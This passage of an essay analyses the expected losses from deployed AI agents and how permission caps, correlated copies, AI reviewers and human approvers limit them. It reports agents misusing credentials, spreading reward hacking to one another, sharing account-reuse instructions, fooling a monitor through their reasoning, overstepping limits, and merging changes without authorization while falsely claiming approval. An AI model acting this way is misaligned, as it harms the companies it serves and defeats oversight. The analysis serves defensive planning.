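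Take the refund agent again. With a one-hour token and no cap, it could lose $360,000, and a cap of 50 refunds reduces that to $5,000. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it misuses its credential once in a year, and that a better model would cut this to 1%. (Both chances are invented.)

| Safeguard | Chance in a year | Largest loss | Expected loss, at most |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 10% | $360,000 | $36,000 |
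| Better model | 1% | $360,000 | $3,600 |
| Cap | 10% | $5,000 | $500 |
| Both | 1% | $5,000 | $50 |

Cutting either the chance of misuse or the maximum loss to a tenth has the same effect on the expected loss. But the company can only guess at the chance, while it sets the cap on losses itself, so the cap also limits the expected loss if the guess is wrong. If the better model's true chance of misuse is 50%, the expected loss is up to $180,000 without the cap and up to $2,500 with it.

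Some losses can't be capped this way. If an agent must read a customer database whose disclosure would cost $10 million, the largest loss stays at $10 million as long as the agent can also send data out. Lowering the annual chance of misuse from 10% to 1% then reduces the expected loss by up to $900,000 a year, which makes the choice of model the most valuable decision left.

Rare, severe cases probably account for most of the cost of agent misbehavior. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of it and classes 40.7% as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe. The reports can't show how often agents misbehave, because they are unverified, a language model sorted them, and people seldom post about an agent that behaved well. If a minor incident costs $100, a significant one $5,000 and a severe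 one $500,000, the 121 severe cases make up about 95% of the total cost. A model that made half as many trivial mistakes but as many severe ones would save very little.

The two factors also affect each other. A company that trusts its model tends to give it more access. If a new model is ten times less likely to misuse its permissions, but the company gives it permissions that could do a hundred times the damage, the expected loss can go up tenfold. Tight permissions can also make misuse more likely, because they make some tasks impossible, and both AISI and Anthropic link impossible tasks to agents overstepping their limits. Doubling the refund agent's chance of misuse to 20% would still leave the capped loss at no more than $1,000 a year. A workaround that led the agent to a credential the cap doesn't cover would be much more serious.

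### Copies that fail together

Suppose a company has 100 refund agents, each with a 1% chance of misuse on any given day and its own $5,000 cap. If these failures are independent, about one agent fails per day, and more than five fail on only about one day in 2,000. The company could plan for losses of up to $25,000 a day and rarely exceed that.

But 100 copies of one model share the same flaws. If a kind of email misleads one copy, it may mislead them all, and an attacker can send it to all of them at once. Suppose such an email arrives on one day in a hundred and misleads every copy. The average loss is still $5,000 a day, but the full $500,000 is lost on a single day. Individual caps allow that entire loss, while a cap on the agents' combined total would limit it.

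Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This means the ten runs with unsanctioned actions were not all independent.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The tasks had an automatic check that agents could fool, so these rates may not apply to other kinds of misuse. The results suggest that a company should keep refused attempts out of any record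 its other agents can read.

Using a second model as a reviewer has the same problem. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of tasks and an independent reviewer misses 1% of those mistakes, one task in 10,000 goes wrong. If the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots and misses 80% of them, 80 tasks in 10,000 go wrong.

A reviewer that relies on the agent's explanation can repeat the agent's mistake, even if the two are different models. Anthropic ran its monitor, which uses Opus 4.8, on the transcript of Mythos 5's attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it read the agent's reasoning and accepted that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

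### Asking a person

Human approval adds a third factor to the calculation: the share of harmful requests that the person fails to stop. If the uncapped refund agent's expected loss is $36,000, an approver who catches 90% of harmful requests reduces it to $3,600. An approver who has stopped paying attention and catches only 20% reduces it to $28,800.

The maintainer in AISI's worst case refused the code despite pressure from several invented people, which is encouraging evidence for approval. Another member of the public suspected the agent's code and opened it only in an isolated environment. But these people were dealing with strangers. An employee who approves requests from the company's own agent all day has less reason to be suspicious, and nearly every request will be fine. Under the approval rule that Waghmare and Sufi tested, agents asked about 1.6 times per run. At 200 runs a day,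 that comes to 80,000 requests in a year of 250 working days. The approver may have to spot a harmful request after approving tens of thousands of others.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If two requests in 1,000 are harmful, a careful person who catches both still approves 99.8%, while somebody who never reads approves 100%. A company could test whether its reviewers are reading by planting a few requests that should be refused and counting how many they refuse. It could repeat the test after a few months to see whether attention has slipped.

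People have fewer decisions to make when software handles the routine requests. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a classifier checks proposed actions and shows the user a dialog after three refusals in a row. Anthropic estimates that the classifier would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, so a person would probably have heard about those attacks quickly. It would have refused only 7% of the research model's actions. If those refusals were independent, the chance that any three consecutive actions would all be refused is about 1 in 2,900, so the user might never have seen a dialog.

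What approvers see matters as much as how often they are asked. An agent that has wrongly concluded that a real company is part of an exercise will describe the action that way in its request. Anthropic's result with the monitor suggests that requests should show the action itself, such as the recipient, the amount and the file, more prominently than the agent's explanation. That result concerns a model reading transcripts, so it is unclear whether people would improve as much.

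The system that carries out the action also has to receive the approval without it passing through the agent. In the coding sessions Zhang studied, agents merged changes without authorization and falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. A service that looks up the approval itself, as in Santos-Grueiro's commit-time check, doesn't have to rely on the agent's claim.
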